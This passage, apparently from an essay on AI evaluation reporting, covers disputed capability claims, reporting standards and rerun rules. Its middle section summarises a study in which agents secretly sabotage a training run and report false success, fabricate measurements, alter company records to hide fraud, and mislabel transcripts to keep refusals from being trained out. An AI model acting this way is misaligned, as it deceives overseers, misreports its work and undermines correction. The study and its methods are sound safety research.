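| Controls | The program accepted 20 of 20 correct rotas and rejected 20 of 20 with a planted breach. A smaller model with the new prompt produced 1 valid rota out of 60. |
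| Transcripts | All 420 attempts, including the search |
| Proposed verdict | Narrow the claim |

The critic rightly relies on the 68% score from fresh rotas, because the best practice score of 75% was slightly inflated by choosing the best of 12 prompts. Luck can't explain the 68%, since a random rota for more than ten people would almost certainly break a rule. The smaller model's failure suggests that the prompt didn't supply the answer, although the prompt may still have contained a hint that only a stronger model could use.

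The developer can still object, but each objection now concerns a particular line. They might argue that t should be 95%, because a manager needs a rota that works every time. That would be fair if the claim were "Tern 2 is not reliable enough to plan rotas", but the published sentence uses the word "cannot". They might also argue that listing who is available is part of the task and that the prompt gives this step away. The critic could answer by testing a vaguer instruction, such as "Work it out before you reply."

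### From one transcript to a rate

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report on Anthropic's research blog, shows how to present cases that researchers went looking for. The team wrote simulated workplaces, ran models in them and read the transcripts. For each type of misconduct, the report starts with the clearest transcript, describes what happened in similar runs, and estimates how often the behaviour occurs.

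In the first case, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent in a fictional project to remove certain internal representations from a model. It has objected to the project, and the project lead has said the decision is final. Gemini secretly replaces a file so the training runs normally but removes nothing, then reports success. It admits the change only when the lead asks directly what the training run used. In another run, it alters the training code and invents the expected measurements.

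The team ran the same scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and a judge model, GPT-5.5, classified the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 runs, and in eight others it interfered but told the team. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. Gemini's rate of secret interference in this scenario is probably between 34% and 74%, so the transcript is not a rare result for that model. Any one of the ten models with no secret interference could still have a rate of up to 14%, because each was run only 20 times. The 200 runs together limit only the average rate across the ten.

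Running the scenario again corrects for the chance that a single transcript was a fluke, but not for the choice of scenario. The team developed this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models might fail in a version adjusted to them. Lynch and colleagues therefore advise against ranking models by these rates. For the same reason, the 55% rate is not an estimate of how often Gemini sabotages real work.

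Similar runs can also keep a reader from badly misjudging a model's behaviour on the basis of one transcript. In a simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a payment to himself and removed it from the accounts. It altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. In one similar run it refused to send a misleading notice, and in another it warned the investors without telling the founder.

The report's last example has the weakest link between a case and a rate. After failing to send confidential safety results outside the company, Claude Opus 4.5 encourages a hesitant employee to raise the matter publicly and drafts her message. The team had no reliable automatic way to detect such coaching, so it counted only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information out. Opus 4.5 did so in none of 20 runs. This result is consistent with the transcript because it measures a different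 behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how often Opus 4.5 coaches people.

The report also shows why the record needs to include the grader's full instructions. In a separate experiment, models had to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for that training instead, it chose the wrong label in 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the stated use of the label.

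The team first measured 50.0% instead of 74.4%, because a limit of 10,000 tokens cut off some calls before Opus 4.8 gave a label. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Claude Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls. A record that listed only wrong labels would make it look as if the stricter definition had almost solved the problem.

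Lynch and colleagues published all the transcripts from their experiments, so a critic can check a particular run and dispute the judge model's verdict. This is especially valuable because their error bars cover only chance variation between runs, not mistakes by the judge.

### What current reporting standards cover

Most published results fall far short of such a record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

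Several standards now exist, but they serve different purposes:

| Standard | Purpose | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Compare published results from many sources | Benchmark, model and run details, who reported the result, and whether scores are comparable |
| Kaur's template | Judge a test in which few or no harmful answers appeared | Type of trial, exact counts, upper limit, success rate against a positive control, and the claim the result supports |
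| *SafeLLM4SE* | Report repeated runs in software engineering | Number of runs, variation, stopping rule, budget and model version |
| *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* | Allow other researchers to repeat a study | Exact version, prompt, settings, software, access date and variation between runs |

Reuel and colleagues also compare older tools. They class Inspect and Every Eval Ever as formats for recording individual runs, and STREAM and Eval Factsheets as partial guides to what a report should contain. In their comparison, only Evaluation Cards fully covers all three of reporting, run data and benchmark facts. It also collects much of this information automatically, which helps because people rarely fill in long forms voluntarily.

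Automatic collection misses some information that matters for wedge cases, though. Evaluation Cards leaves pilot runs and commitments made before a test to separate documents, because published results seldom contain them. Published results also seldom include the number of prompts that a critic tried and discarded. Kaur's template covers the strength of a clean test much better, but it has 22 fields, and several, including q₀, are hard to estimate. A critic reporting a single case could reasonably use Evaluation Cards for the settings, Kaur's rows on trials and controls for any clean results, and a plain list of everything they tried.

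### Reruns, rules and verdicts

A rerun by someone with no stake in the outcome is the best test of a disputed case, but reruns are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Different settings may explain many of these differences, which is another reason to record the settings.

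A rerun will almost never reproduce a score exactly. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* counts a rerun as successful if its result falls within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations. The margin has to allow for chance in both the original test and the rerun. In the Tern 2 case, a score on 60 rotas has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and a fair margin is 17 points. If the two sides set the margin at 12 points because they allowed only for chance in the first score, they would reject about one faithful rerun in six.

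Agreement with the first score is less important than whether the result is above t. With 60 fresh rotas and a threshold of 50%, the two sides could agree on this rule:

| Valid rotas out of 60 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 38 or more | The success rate is above 50%, and the case stands. |
| 23 to 37 | The result is unclear, and they need more rotas. |
| 22 or fewer | The success rate is below 50%, and the case fails. |

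If Tern 2's true rate is 68%, this test has roughly an 80% chance of confirming the case. Using 120 rotas, of which at least 71 would have to be valid, raises that chance above 95%. The extra rotas take little effort and make an inconclusive result less likely.

Before the rerun, both sides should agree on the rule, C, t, the grader and who will settle disputed grades. Otherwise the developer can decide afterwards that the successful prompt was unfair, and the critic can lower t until the case succeeds. Kaur similarly recommends that developers publish the categories of harm, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide on a release. Nobody can list every prompt in advance, so an agreement about C has to describe what kinds of help are not allowed. The disputes over GPT-3's nonsense questions and Apple's puzzles lasted as long as they did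 partly because the two sides had never agreed on such terms.

Benchmark maintainers are best placed to decide whether an item or grader is faulty, and they can correct every model's score at once, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. But they may be slow to admit their own mistakes, and some don't reply at all. Kaur wants independent bodies to keep private test items and to judge whether an evaluation can support the claim made from it. The right value of t depends on what people will use the model for, so neither maintainers nor independent testers can work it out from the data. A hospital and a hobbyist might reach different verdicts from the same rerun.

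A case can end in three ways:

- **The claim is withdrawn.** This is right when the case stands and the original result has no sound use. If the rerun showed that the developer's program had been rejecting valid rotas, the 5% would be meaningless and the developer should retract the sentence about Tern 2.
- **The claim is narrowed.** The case stands, but the original result is also reproducible. The developer could then write: "Tern 2 rarely plans a valid rota for more than ten staff when asked for the finished rota only. When asked to list availability first, it succeeds about two thirds of the time."
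- **The claim is upheld.** The case fails because the success doesn't recur, the grader was wrong, the prompt gave away the answer, or the condition lies outside C. The critic's record should remain public, so that others don't repeat the same search.

If the rerun is inconclusive, or the developer retired the model before anyone could run it again, the claim should stay marked as disputed. The developer should add the verdict, whatever it is, to the report containing the claim, because people who cite the claim are much more likely to read that report than the critic's record.
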